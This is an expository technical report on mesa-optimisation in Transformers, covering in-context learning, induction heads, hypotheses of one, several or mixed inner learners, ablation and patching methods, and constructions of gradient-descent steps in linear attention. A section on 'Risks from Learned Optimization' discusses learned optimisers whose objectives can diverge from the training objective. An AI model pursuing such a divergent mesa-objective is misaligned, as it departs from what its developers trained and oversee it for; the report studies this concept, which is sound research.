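# Mesa-optimisation in Transformers trained on next-token prediction: one inner learner, several, or a mixture

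## Background: next-token prediction, learning from context and inner optimisers

Mesa-optimisation occurs when an optimisation process, such as training a neural network, produces a system that itself optimises something when it runs. Researchers have looked for it in Transformers, the neural networks behind most large language models, because a trained Transformer can do something that resembles learning. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and the weights then stay fixed. But the network can still infer a rule from a few examples in its input and apply it to the next case. One hypothesis is that training produces a learning algorithm inside the network that starts afresh on each new input. If so, a network might contain one such algorithm, several that compete to determine its output, or several whose outputs it combines in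 a weighted sum.

### Next-token prediction and the Transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Autoregressive training teaches a model to predict each next element of a sequence from the elements before it. Multiplied together, these predictions give the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence:

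P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For text, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11. Many experiments on inner learners use sequences of numerical vectors in place of words, and there the usual loss is the squared error. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues minimise

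L(θ) = E[ ½ Σₜ ‖eₜ₊₁ − fₜ(e₁, …, eₜ; θ)‖² ]

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the elements of the sequence, fₜ is the model's prediction from the first t of them, θ stands for the weights, and E averages over training sequences. The formula measures prediction error and has no term for how the model should arrive at its predictions, so any learning algorithm inside the model is a by-product of reducing that error.

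A Transformer first turns each token into a vector, and each layer then adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which work on one position at a time. An MLP block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Most models also rescale the vectors between these steps, which is called layer normalisation. A last matrix converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

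Every layer adds its output to the same stream, so the final scores are a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this sum with one term for each attention unit, one for each MLP block and one for the original token. Several circuits can therefore contribute to one prediction without a separate component to combine them. But the terms are not independent, because later layers compute their outputs from what earlier layers have added.

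Most theories of inner learners place the learning in attention. At each position, an attention layer multiplies the residual stream by three trained matrices to produce three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes the remaining steps. The layer scores the current position and every earlier one by taking the dot product of the current query with that position's key. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors. A layer usually runs several such units, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

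Linear self-attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. Suppose that the query is 1 and that two stored positions have keys 2 and 0 and values 10 and 20. The scores are 2 and 0. Softmax attention turns them into weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and outputs about 11.2, while linear attention outputs 2 × 10 + 0 × 20 = 20. The simplification permits a useful piece of algebra. If K and V are the matrices of keys and values so far, and q is the query, then

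V(Kᵀq) = (VKᵀ)q

Using the right-hand side, the layer can store one matrix of fixed size, VKᵀ, instead of the individual keys and values. At each token, it adds the product of the new value and the new key to this matrix. Irie and Gershman call the entries of such a matrix fast weights, which change with every token while the trained weights stay fixed.

Linear attention is convenient, but *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) finds that it loses the normalisation of the weights and the sharpness with which softmax attention can single out one position. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) derives linear attention as the first-order term in a series expansion of softmax attention, which makes it a rough approximation of the standard layer. Irie and Gershman report that plain linear Transformers also perform well below softmax ones in practice. Refined versions have nonetheless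 entered released models, often alongside other kinds of attention. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced 59 records of model releases and found growing use of designs that assign different mechanisms to different layers. The difference between linear and softmax attention matters for the study of inner learners because von Oswald and colleagues prove their theorems for linear attention. They also run experiments on softmax models, but the theorems are only hypotheses about those models.

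### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is improvement in a model's predictions from material in its input, with its weights unchanged. Consider a prompt that lists pairs of numbers:

1 → 3, 4 → 12, 2 → 6, 5 → ?

After the first pair, the rule could be "add two" or "multiply by three". The second pair rules out addition, so a model that has used both pairs will answer 15. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways researchers measure this ability. One is to give the model a few examples of a task and score its answers. The other is to compare its loss late in a text with its loss early on; the paper subtracts the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. The second measure includes everything that a longer context contributes, but it cannot isolate any particular behaviour.

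The correct answer, 15, doesn't show how the model found it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two competing theories. The first is that the model stored many patterns during training, including "multiply by three", and recognises which of them the prompt matches. The second is that the model runs a learning procedure on the examples in the prompt and works out the multiplier from them.

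The simplest version of such a procedure fits a line with one parameter. Take two noisy pairs, 1 → 2 and 2 → 5, and the rule y = wx. No w fits both exactly. Least squares chooses the w that minimises the sum of squared errors, here written with a conventional factor of one half:

L(w) = ½[(2 − w)² + (5 − 2w)²]

The minimum lies where the slope of L is zero, at w = (1 × 2 + 2 × 5) / (1² + 2²) = 2.4. For a new input of 3, the prediction is 7.2.

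Gradient descent reaches the same answer in steps. It starts from a guess, computes the slope of the loss there and moves the guess a little way downhill. The slope in this example is 5w − 12. From w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the successive guesses are 1.2, 1.8 and 2.1, and each step halves the remaining distance to 2.4. A step size of 0.2 reaches 2.4 in one step. A step size of 0.5 overshoots to 6, then −3, then 10.5, and moves further away with each step. With many parameters, the loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others, so no single step size works well in all of them. Preconditioning reduces this problem by rescaling the data or the gradients so that fewer steps are needed.

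The same method trains the Transformer, with millions or billions of weights in place of w. Under the inner-learner hypothesis, a second, much smaller fit takes place inside the network's activations, the temporary values it computes for one input. The first step from zero sets w to a sum of input-target products, which is a form that linear attention can compute. The number of steps would also affect the output. A network that took one step of size 0.1 would output 3.6, while an exact solver would output 7.2.

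Some in-context learning needs no fitting of this kind. Elhage and colleagues analysed small Transformers made only of attention layers and found a circuit that they named the induction head. It looks for earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts what followed them. In the sequence 7, 4, 9, 1, 7, for example, a head in the first layer copies into each position a record of the token before it, so the position that holds 4 also carries the information "preceded by 7". In the second layer, the induction head at the final 7 forms a query that matches this record. It attends to the position that holds 4, copies that token and raises its score as the next prediction. The circuit needs two layers because the key in the second layer must contain information that a head in the first layer has already moved. It also works on repeated strings of random tokens, where statistics from the training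 data could not help.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 Transformers during training and found that induction heads formed in the same early period in which in-context learning improved sharply. In small models, switching these heads off removed much of the ability to learn in context. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more direct evidence from an experiment on artificial token sequences. Removing the induction heads reduced language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it must also have helped. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

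Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified Transformer and found that the training time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. An induction head uses the context to improve predictions, but it does so by lookup and copying, with no visible error that it reduces step by step. Researchers disagree about whether such a mechanism counts as an optimiser.

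### Optimisers that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary for that dispute. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. Good results alone do not make a system an optimiser, because the definition concerns internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the search that led to its shape.

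The base optimiser is the outer training procedure, such as gradient descent on the weights, and the base objective is the loss it reduces. If the base optimiser finds a model that is itself an optimiser, that model is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"), and its objective is the mesa-objective. In the line-fitting example, the base objective is the average prediction error over all training sequences, while the mesa-objective would be the squared error on the two pairs in the prompt. The two can differ because programmers choose the base objective, whereas the mesa-objective emerges from training. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced humans, who pursue their own aims and sometimes decide against having children.

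"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses "mesa-optimiser" to mean the whole network, not a subsystem or a small agent within it. Later work on Transformers uses the term more loosely. Von Oswald and colleagues apply it to a mechanism that spans several layers, and only this looser sense allows a network to contain more than one mesa-optimiser. In this report, "mesa-optimiser" covers both a learned model and a process inside it, while "inner learner" means any procedure in the forward pass (the single run from input to output) that fits a predictor to the context, whether or not it counts as an optimiser.

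Why expect training to produce such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues' main reason is the diversity of tasks. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose that an environment contains N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimiser has P bits to spend. A model that can perform x bits of optimisation for itself at run time costs f(x) of these, and the remainder must cover all N situations. Each situation then receives

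(P − f(x)) / N + x

The base optimiser's contribution to each situation shrinks as the number of situations, N, grows, while the model's own contribution goes in full to whatever situation it faces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each bit of optimisation the model does at run time uses up 50 bits of optimisation in training. With 10 situations, an extra run-time bit takes 5 bits from each situation's share and adds 1, so storing rules of thumb works better. With 1,000 situations, it takes 0.05 bits and adds 1, so optimising at run time works better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it makes the strong assumption that situations share nothing.

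Their second reason is compression. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of the turns through one long maze. However, a limit on computation at run time favours rules worked out in advance, and a Transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute each prediction. Gradient descent also moves by small improvements, so a partly formed optimiser must already be useful for training to reach a complete one. Sequence prediction still resembles the case with large N whenever each training sequence follows its own rule, since one fitting procedure can handle rules too numerous to store answers for.

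### Mixtures of experts

The possibility that a network weights and adds several inner learners borrows its image from an established design. A mixture of experts consists of several sub-predictors, the experts, and a gate that looks at the input and sets how much each expert counts. With experts E₁ to Eₘ and gate weights g₁ to gₘ, which are usually positive and sum to one, the output is

y = g₁(x)E₁(x) + … + gₘ(x)Eₘ(x)

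If one expert predicts 10, another predicts 20 and the gate gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the mixture predicts 13. In large language models the experts are typically MLP blocks, and the gate saves computation by sending each token to only a few of them. Engineers build the gate and the experts into such a model, and training sets their parameters.

The models studied here have no built-in expert layers. Those of von Oswald and colleagues, for example, range from attention-only networks to deep Transformers with attention, layer normalisation and ordinary MLP blocks. Training must therefore have built any mixture of inner learners from these parts. They are suitable enough, because attention heads add their outputs to a shared stream and a softmax produces positive weights that sum to one, as a gate does. Elhage and colleagues showed that even a Transformer with a single attention layer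 and no MLP blocks amounts to an ensemble of simple predictors, one based on the current token alone and others that combine it with an earlier token. Conversely, a language model with built-in expert layers need not contain several inner learners, because choosing between MLP blocks for a token is different from weighting several fits to the context.

### Plain sequences and regression prompts

Much of the evidence on inner learners comes from regression-prompt training, which uses small regression problems instead of ordinary sequences. For each prompt, researchers choose a rule such as y = wx with a new w, draw some inputs, compute the targets and present the pairs, followed by an input with no target. The model can do well only if it infers the rule from the pairs, so the training task is itself a small learning problem. Von Oswald and colleagues, who had used this method in earlier work,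 remark that in-context learning is then "forced" by the training regime rather than emerging on its own.

A model trained on plain sequences has more to learn than one trained on regression prompts. Take 1, 2, 4, 8, in which each number is twice the last. The sequence contains the training pairs 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 4 → 8, but nothing marks them as pairs, and the 2 and the 4 each serve first as a target and then as an input. To fit the multiplier, the model must first copy neighbouring tokens into one position so that each input is stored with its target, a step called token binding. Regression prompts often make this step unnecessary by placing both in a single token. The model must also predict at every position, which requires a separate fit to the tokens seen up to that point. Von Oswald and colleagues describe this as a series of loss functions, one for each time step.

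Results from regression prompts are therefore good evidence about which algorithms a Transformer can learn when the task requires one, but weaker evidence that next-token prediction leads to the same algorithms. The plain sequences in these experiments also differ from text. They come from artificial dynamical systems, in which a fixed rule maps each state to the next, and in some of these systems the model receives only part of the state.

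## What one, several or a mixture of inner learners would mean

Suppose a Transformer reads the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 5 and then outputs about 7.2 for the input 3. It may have fitted a line through the origin by least squares, recalled a stored rule, chosen between two learning procedures or averaged the results of several. Each possibility corresponds to a hypothesis about what training produced. In the formulas below, C is the context (the pairs x₁ → y₁ up to xₙ → yₙ), x is the new input and ŷ is the prediction.

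### The four hypotheses

Under the retrieval hypothesis, the network contains no inner learner. Its weights store a finite set of rules f₁, …, f_K, and the context only helps to identify one of them:

ŷ = f_k(x), where k = match(C)

A network that stored only the multipliers 2 and 3 could recognise either from examples in the prompt, but no number of examples would let it multiply by 10. Fixed heuristics, such as repeating the most recent target, belong in the same category.

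Under the single-learner hypothesis, the network fits one model to the context and applies it to the new input:

ŷ = h(x; Φ̂), where Φ̂ approximately minimises Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, h(xᵢ; Φ)) + R(Φ)

Here h is a family of models, such as all lines through the origin, and Φ holds the parameters. The function ℓ measures the error on one pair, and R is an optional penalty on large parameters. The network might take one gradient step, take many, or solve for the minimum directly.

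Under the selection hypothesis, the network contains several learners, A₁ to A_m, and uses one of them for each context:

ŷ = A_s(C, x), where s = select(C)

*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a Transformer can work this way. One of its constructions checks whether the targets in the context are all 0 or 1. If they are, the network approximates logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two classes an item belongs to. If the targets are spread over other values, it approximates least squares.

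Under the mixture hypothesis, the network runs several learners and adds their outputs with weights:

ŷ = g₁A₁(C, x) + … + g_mA_m(C, x)

Selection is the extreme case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the two hypotheses shade into each other.

Retrieval also has a soft version, in which the network averages its stored rules and gives more weight to those that match the context better. This is a mixture of experts, but the context changes only how much weight each expert gets in the average, not the experts themselves. Much of the evidence for "mixtures" inside Transformers concerns averages of this kind.

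### Where the weights come from

Training can fix the weights g₁ to g_m as constants, or the network can compute them from each context. Only the second arrangement has a gate in the original sense. *Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models* (2026) traces mixtures of experts to work by Jacobs and colleagues in 1991 and by Jordan and Jacobs in 1994, in which the choice among local predictors depended on the input. If two learners predict 10 and 20, constant weights always give the same answer, whereas a gate could give 13 in one context and 18 in another.

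Attention can act as this kind of gate. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) constructs a Transformer that estimates from the context how much each of the last few tokens matters for predicting the next one. Its final-layer attention weights are those estimates, so the softmax does the gating.

Constant weights appear in a model of training by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They write the prediction of a network with two subcircuits, a and b, as

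π̂ ≈ ϑπ̂ₐ + (1 − ϑ)π̂_b

where π̂ₐ and π̂_b are the subcircuits' predictions and ϑ is a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts. Whenever subcircuit a gives the correct next state a higher probability than b does, gradient descent raises ϑ. That also shrinks the gradient that reaches b, which then improves more slowly. The subcircuits compete over the course of training, and the outcome need not depend on what a particular prompt contains. Claims about "competing" learners are easy to misread for this reason.

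One formula can contain both kinds of weight. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, model a Transformer's output as

ŷ = p × M(C, x) + (1 − p) × G(C, x)

The memorising predictor, M, averages over the tasks in the training data, weighted by their probability given the context. The generalising predictor, G, assumes the task could be any member of the wider family the training tasks came from. The outer weight, p, depends on the length of training and the number of training tasks. It is the same for every prompt, while the task weights inside M change with every token.

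Inner learners can also share attention heads, so counting heads can give the wrong number of learners. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a three-head model trained on two regression tasks at once. All three heads contributed to both tasks, and one of them had a negative sign for one task and a positive sign for the other.

### Why outputs alone cannot settle the matter

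Take two coins. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin B with probability 0.2. Someone picks one of them at random and flips it twice, and both flips land heads. Coin A produces this result with probability 0.9² = 0.81 and coin B with probability 0.2² = 0.04. The posterior, which is the probability of each coin given the flips, is therefore

P(A | HH) = 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04) ≈ 0.95

and the best prediction for the next flip is

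P(H | HH) ≈ 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.87

This looks like a mixture of two experts with a gate. One expert always predicts 0.9, the other always predicts 0.2, and the posterior supplies the weights. But a network could compute the same number without any experts. It could store only the odds in favour of coin A, which start at 1, multiply them by 4.5 after each head and by 0.125 after each tail, and output

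(0.9 × odds + 0.2) / (odds + 1)

After two heads the odds are 20.25, and the output is again 0.87. The two methods agree for every sequence of flips, so no test on inputs and outputs could distinguish them. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe trained predictors in terms closer to the second method, as state machines that update sufficient statistics. These are summary numbers that keep everything in the context that matters for the prediction.

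The equivalence is general. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, note that the Bayes-optimal predictor for data from several sources is a mixture with one predictor for each source, weighted by the posterior. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) adds that this mixture is the unique optimum when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. Any network that trains to the optimum will therefore produce outputs that look like a mixture, whatever happens inside it. With infinitely many sources, the mixture can even have a simpler formula than with two. If the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, the average over all possible coins reduces to

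(heads + 1) / (flips + 2)

which is 0.75 after two heads. A network can compute this from two counts.

Regression has the same ambiguity. Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, study data in which each prompt follows one of m linear rules. With rules w₁ to w_m and posterior weights p₁ to p_m, the optimal prediction is

p₁(w₁ · x) + … + p_m(w_m · x) = (p₁w₁ + … + p_mw_m) · x

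The left side adds the outputs of m experts. The right side applies a single rule that the network has inferred from the context.

Reading out intermediate quantities may not help either. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that soft retrieval from a pool of stored rules and ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large parameters, use the same two summaries of the context. When the inputs are single numbers, these are the sum of the squared inputs and the sum of the input-target products. For the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 5, the sums are 5 and 12, and least squares without a penalty divides the second by the first to get a multiplier of 2.4. If a network has stored only the multipliers 2 and 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, their total squared errors on the two pairs are 1 and 2. The posterior weights are then 0.62 and 0.38, and the averaged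 multiplier is 2.38. For the input 3, least squares predicts 7.20 and soft retrieval predicts 7.13. A linear probe that found the sums 5 and 12 in the activations would be consistent with both methods. The pairs 1 → 10 and 2 → 20 would distinguish them, because least squares would find the multiplier 10 and soft retrieval would put nearly all its weight on 3.

Outputs can still rule out some hypotheses. After two heads, hard selection of the likelier coin would predict 0.90 instead of 0.87. The gap shrinks to about 0.002 after four heads, so the test works best with short contexts. Pathak and colleagues made this kind of comparison with 12-layer Transformers and noisy linear rules. In every setting they simulated, the trained network's predictions were closer to the posterior average than to those of the single best-fitting rule. This is good evidence against hard selection in their models,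 but it doesn't show whether the network holds separate experts or one averaged rule.

The same limit applies to Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. With three fitted parameters, it predicted Transformer outputs across many training runs, with a mean R² of 0.97 in linear regression (1 is a perfect fit). But the researchers did not examine the weights, so their result shows that the outputs behave like a weighted sum of M and G, not that the network contains two subcircuits that compute them.

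### What each hypothesis predicts

Researchers also intervene inside the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an average. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Researchers can also write prompts that mix examples from different sources, which may never have occurred together in training.

| Hypothesis | Ablation | Activation patching | Mixed sources |
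|---|---|---|---|
| No inner learner | Removing the matching step leaves a default answer; removing one stored rule harms only its own task | The signal that identifies the rule carries over, but only for stored rules | The output follows one stored rule or a blend of them |
| Single learner | Removing the fitting step harms all tasks together | The fitted parameters carry over, even for a rule absent from training | The output follows one compromise fit |
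| Selection | Removing one learner harms only the contexts that use it | The choice of learner carries over, but that learner still fits the original context | The output jumps between learners as the proportions change |
| Mixture | Removing one learner shifts outputs in proportion to its weight | The gate's weights carry over, but each learner's fit stays the same | With a gate, the weights change as the proportions change; with constant weights, only the fits change |

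For example, a prompt might contain the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and the new input 3, while a donor prompt follows the rule y = 5x. If the network is a single learner, patching in the donor's fitted multiplier changes the answer from 6 to 15. The network could instead mix least squares, which predicts 6, with a learner that copies the target of the nearest earlier input, which predicts 4. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 5.8. If the donor's gate assigns weights of 0.2 and 0.8, patching in those weights changes the output to 4.4. The donor's multiplier of 5 has no effect, because both learners still use the original pairs.

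A successful patch may still fit more than one hypothesis. Gibson and colleagues worked with Markov chains, which generate sequences in which each state depends only on the one before it. They could switch a network's predictions from one chain to another by patching one attention layer's output. The retrieval and single-learner hypotheses both predict this result when the training data included both chains. Their predictions differ when the donor prompt comes from a chain that was not in the training data.

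Suppose half the examples in a mixed prompt follow y = 2x and half follow y = 5x, with the same inputs in each half. One line fitted to all of them has a slope of 3.5, and an equal mixture of the two rules also predicts 3.5x on average. We can distinguish the two hypotheses only if the model outputs a probability distribution. A mixture then gives one peak near 2x and another near 5x, while a single line with noise gives one peak near 3.5x.

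In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 language model, with 86 million parameters, to copy a character from one of eight positions in a string. Each training prompt contained examples of only one task. They then gave the model prompts that mixed examples of copying the second character with examples of copying the sixth. The model divided its probability between the two answers roughly in proportion to the examples. When the examples were evenly split, it put about half on each answer, whereas a model that selected only one task would have put nearly all of it on one.

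The result also counts against one natural candidate for the gate, a Bayesian predictor that assumes one source per prompt. Such a predictor multiplies the evidence from the examples. If each example favours its own task by a factor of ten, then 12 examples of one task and 8 of the other give odds of 10,000 to 1. Xiong and colleagues prove that a Transformer can instead weight each task by the share of examples it explains, which here gives 60 to 40. This matches the observed behaviour better. But the training data contained no mixed prompts, so the training loss did not determine how the model should handle them.

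Ablation can be hard to interpret, partly because researchers can remove a learner in more than one way. Suppose a network combines the outputs of two learners as 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. Deleting the first term leaves 6. If a softmax produces the weights, excluding the first learner before the softmax raises the other's weight to 1 and gives 20. Redundancy can also hide a learner. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a circuit in which either of two components is enough. Corrupting only one has no effect, so each looks unnecessary. Restoring one component at a time in a corrupted run reveals both.

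A drop in performance that is smaller than expected may suggest a backup learner. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one layer of attention heads from a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation. Instead of deleting an important signal outright, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 in the intact model through 0 to −1, where the signal is reversed. A component that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat at first and then rise. In most cases they found a straight line:

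E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the later component's contribution to the answer, "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ is a constant slope. Of 81 directions that the signal could reach in four language models, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope works against the signal even in the intact model, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. The researchers studied true-or-false judgements and one well-known circuit in GPT-2, not inner learners, but the results still give a reason to check for a switch at intermediate strengths before inferring selection from a recovery after ablation.

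The effects of separate components may not be additive, either. In the network studied in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), attention heads that each improved at the task on their own often interacted in ways that made the whole network worse. Ablating the heads separately would not measure each one's share of such a network's output.

Even a full account of the internals might leave more than one answer. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) showed that trained agents and Bayes-optimal ones could approximately simulate each other's computations. But the two coin predictors described earlier could also simulate each other, since the odds and the posterior weights carry the same information. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained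 networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed the same causal tests. The claim that a network holds exactly two learners therefore depends partly on which decompositions the researchers considered.

### What counts as an optimiser

Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately used "mesa-optimiser" to mean the whole network. Hubinger later explained that the alternative name "inner optimizer" had regularly led readers to imagine several subsystems emerging inside the network.

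There is also a dispute about the word "optimiser", which arose over earlier work on regression prompts by von Oswald and colleagues. They had shown that one layer of linear attention can carry out a gradient step on the squared error. A forum post about the work, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, quotes both sides. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied that the label was "vacuous" for a computation that cannot adapt to a different objective. Any program maximises some function, even if only one that rewards doing exactly what the program does. On this view, the network contains a formula that happens to equal the gradient of the squared error, not a general procedure that could take the gradient of some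 other loss.

Others answered that the work did fit the published definition, since gradient descent is an optimisation algorithm and the squared error is an objective. Some commenters wanted to reserve the term for systems that weigh the real-world consequences of their outputs, but that would exclude the gradient descent that trains the network. In a further reply, one commenter granted that these learners only improve a model's fit to the data in the prompt, but argued that they weaken one argument against mesa-optimisation, which is that training is unlikely to favour an internal optimiser at all.

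The post's author accepted that requiring the ability to change objectives was sensible, but asked how much of that ability was needed. The author asked whether a circuit would qualify if the prompt could switch it among three losses, or if only a change to one internal parameter could switch it, and suspected there was no sharp boundary.

Hubinger and colleagues partly anticipated the charge of vacuity. They distinguish the mesa-objective, which must be represented inside the system, from a "behavioral objective", which an observer infers from what the system does. They accept that even a brick arguably has a behavioral objective. The disagreement is therefore about what it means for a network to represent an objective explicitly.

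*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, another forum post, argues against looking for a clean optimiser module. It compares a Transformer to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics shaped by earlier searches. It argues that a tangle of heuristics and partial searches is more likely, because repeating the same step in layer after layer would waste a limited number of layers. It also argues that asking whether Transformers "truly" mesa-optimise is meaningless. A commenter objected that small Transformers had closely matched gradient descent on regression tasks, and that repeating a general procedure might be worthwhile if it reduced the loss on many of them. The post's argument is more persuasive for tasks such as planning, which can need a long search of unpredictable length, than for fitting a line, which takes only a few matrix products.

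Three simple calculations show where the definitions disagree. The first is a single gradient step on the squared error for the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 5, which moves the multiplier from 0 to 1.2 at a step size of 0.1. This counts as mesa-optimisation in von Oswald and colleagues' usage if training produced the mechanism. It is a doubtful case under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the network compares no alternatives and never computes the loss. It fails nostalgebraist's test because a step on the absolute error would give 0.3 and require a different circuit. A single step from zero is also not enough to identify the objective, because the step that reduces the squared error is the same as the step that increases the sum of the products of predictions and targets. The two differ only from the second step onwards.

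The closed-form solution computes 2.4 directly. A strict reading of the search requirement also excludes this method, since the network never examines a second candidate. This is awkward, because a cruder method that tries 1.2, 1.8 and 2.1 in turn fits the definition better. Von Oswald and colleagues also designed an attention layer, the mesa-layer, that solves a least-squares problem at every position. By their own usage, the layer alone isn't a mesa-optimiser, because they built the solver into it.

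A lookup table is the clearest example of a predictor that isn't an optimiser. For the two coins, it could store 0.87 under "two heads, no tails" and a similar number for every other count. It isn't an optimiser under any definition in the dispute, because all the optimisation happened before the network read its prompt. Its outputs would still match those of the Bayesian mixture on every context it covered. The table could also be small enough to be plausible. For sequences of up to 100 flips, it would need more than 10³⁰ entries if it had one for each sequence, but 5,151 if it had one for each combination of heads and tails counts.

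## Proofs by construction: what attention layers are able to compute

To prove by construction that a network can carry out an algorithm, researchers write down weights that make it do so, without training the network. Every hypothesis that includes an inner learner requires that such weights exist for fitting a model to the context. Researchers have found them for one learner, for several with a choice among them, and for averages of several.

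### One layer, one gradient step

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gave the basic result for regression prompts. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2023) extended it to plain sequences in Proposition 1.

Take a sequence s₁, s₂, … in which a linear rule maps each element to the next. The inner model predicts sₜ₊₁ as Φsₜ, where Φ is a matrix of parameters, or a single number if the elements are numbers. Once the network has read t elements, the squared error over the context is

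Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖², with i running from 1 to t − 1

One gradient step of size η from a starting value Φ₀ gives new parameters Φ₁, and applying them to the current element gives the prediction

Φ₁sₜ = Φ₀sₜ + η Σᵢ (sᵢ₊₁ − Φ₀sᵢ)(sᵢ · sₜ)

Each term of the sum is a vector multiplied by the dot product of an earlier element and the current one, as in linear attention. The key is sᵢ, the query is sₜ, and the value is the scaled prediction error η(sᵢ₊₁ − Φ₀sᵢ).

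To compute the errors, the layer needs each target beside its input. Proposition 1 therefore assumes tokens with three parts, which hold the starting prediction, the current element and the previous element:

eₜ = [Φ₀sₜ, sₜ, sₜ₋₁]

The trained matrices of a linear attention head matter only through two products. W_kᵀW_q sets the scores, and PW_v sets what the head writes into the residual stream (P is the head's output matrix). The construction chooses them as follows, where each entry is a block and I is the identity matrix:

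```
          | 0   ηI   −ηΦ₀ |                | 0   0   0 |
P W_v  =  | 0   0     0   |    W_kᵀ W_q =  | 0   0   0 |
          | 0   0     0   |                | 0   I   0 |
```

W_kᵀW_q compares the previous element in the attended token with the current element in the querying token. PW_v computes the scaled error from the attended token and adds it to the starting prediction in the first slot.

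Consider the sequence 8, 4, 2, with a starting parameter of 0 and a step size of 0.01. The context contains the pairs 8 → 4 and 4 → 2. The slope of the loss at zero is −(8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = −40, so the step moves the parameter to 0.4, and the prediction after 2 is 0.8. Least squares would give 40 / (8² + 4²) = 0.5 and a prediction of 1. The attention layer arrives at 0.8 by another route:

| Attended token | Key | Score with query 2 | Value | Contribution |
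|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 4, 8] | 8 | 16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| [0, 2, 4] | 4 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The contributions add up to 0.8. If the layer instead multiplies values by keys first, as in the fast-weight form of linear attention, it computes 0.04 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.4, which is the fitted parameter itself.

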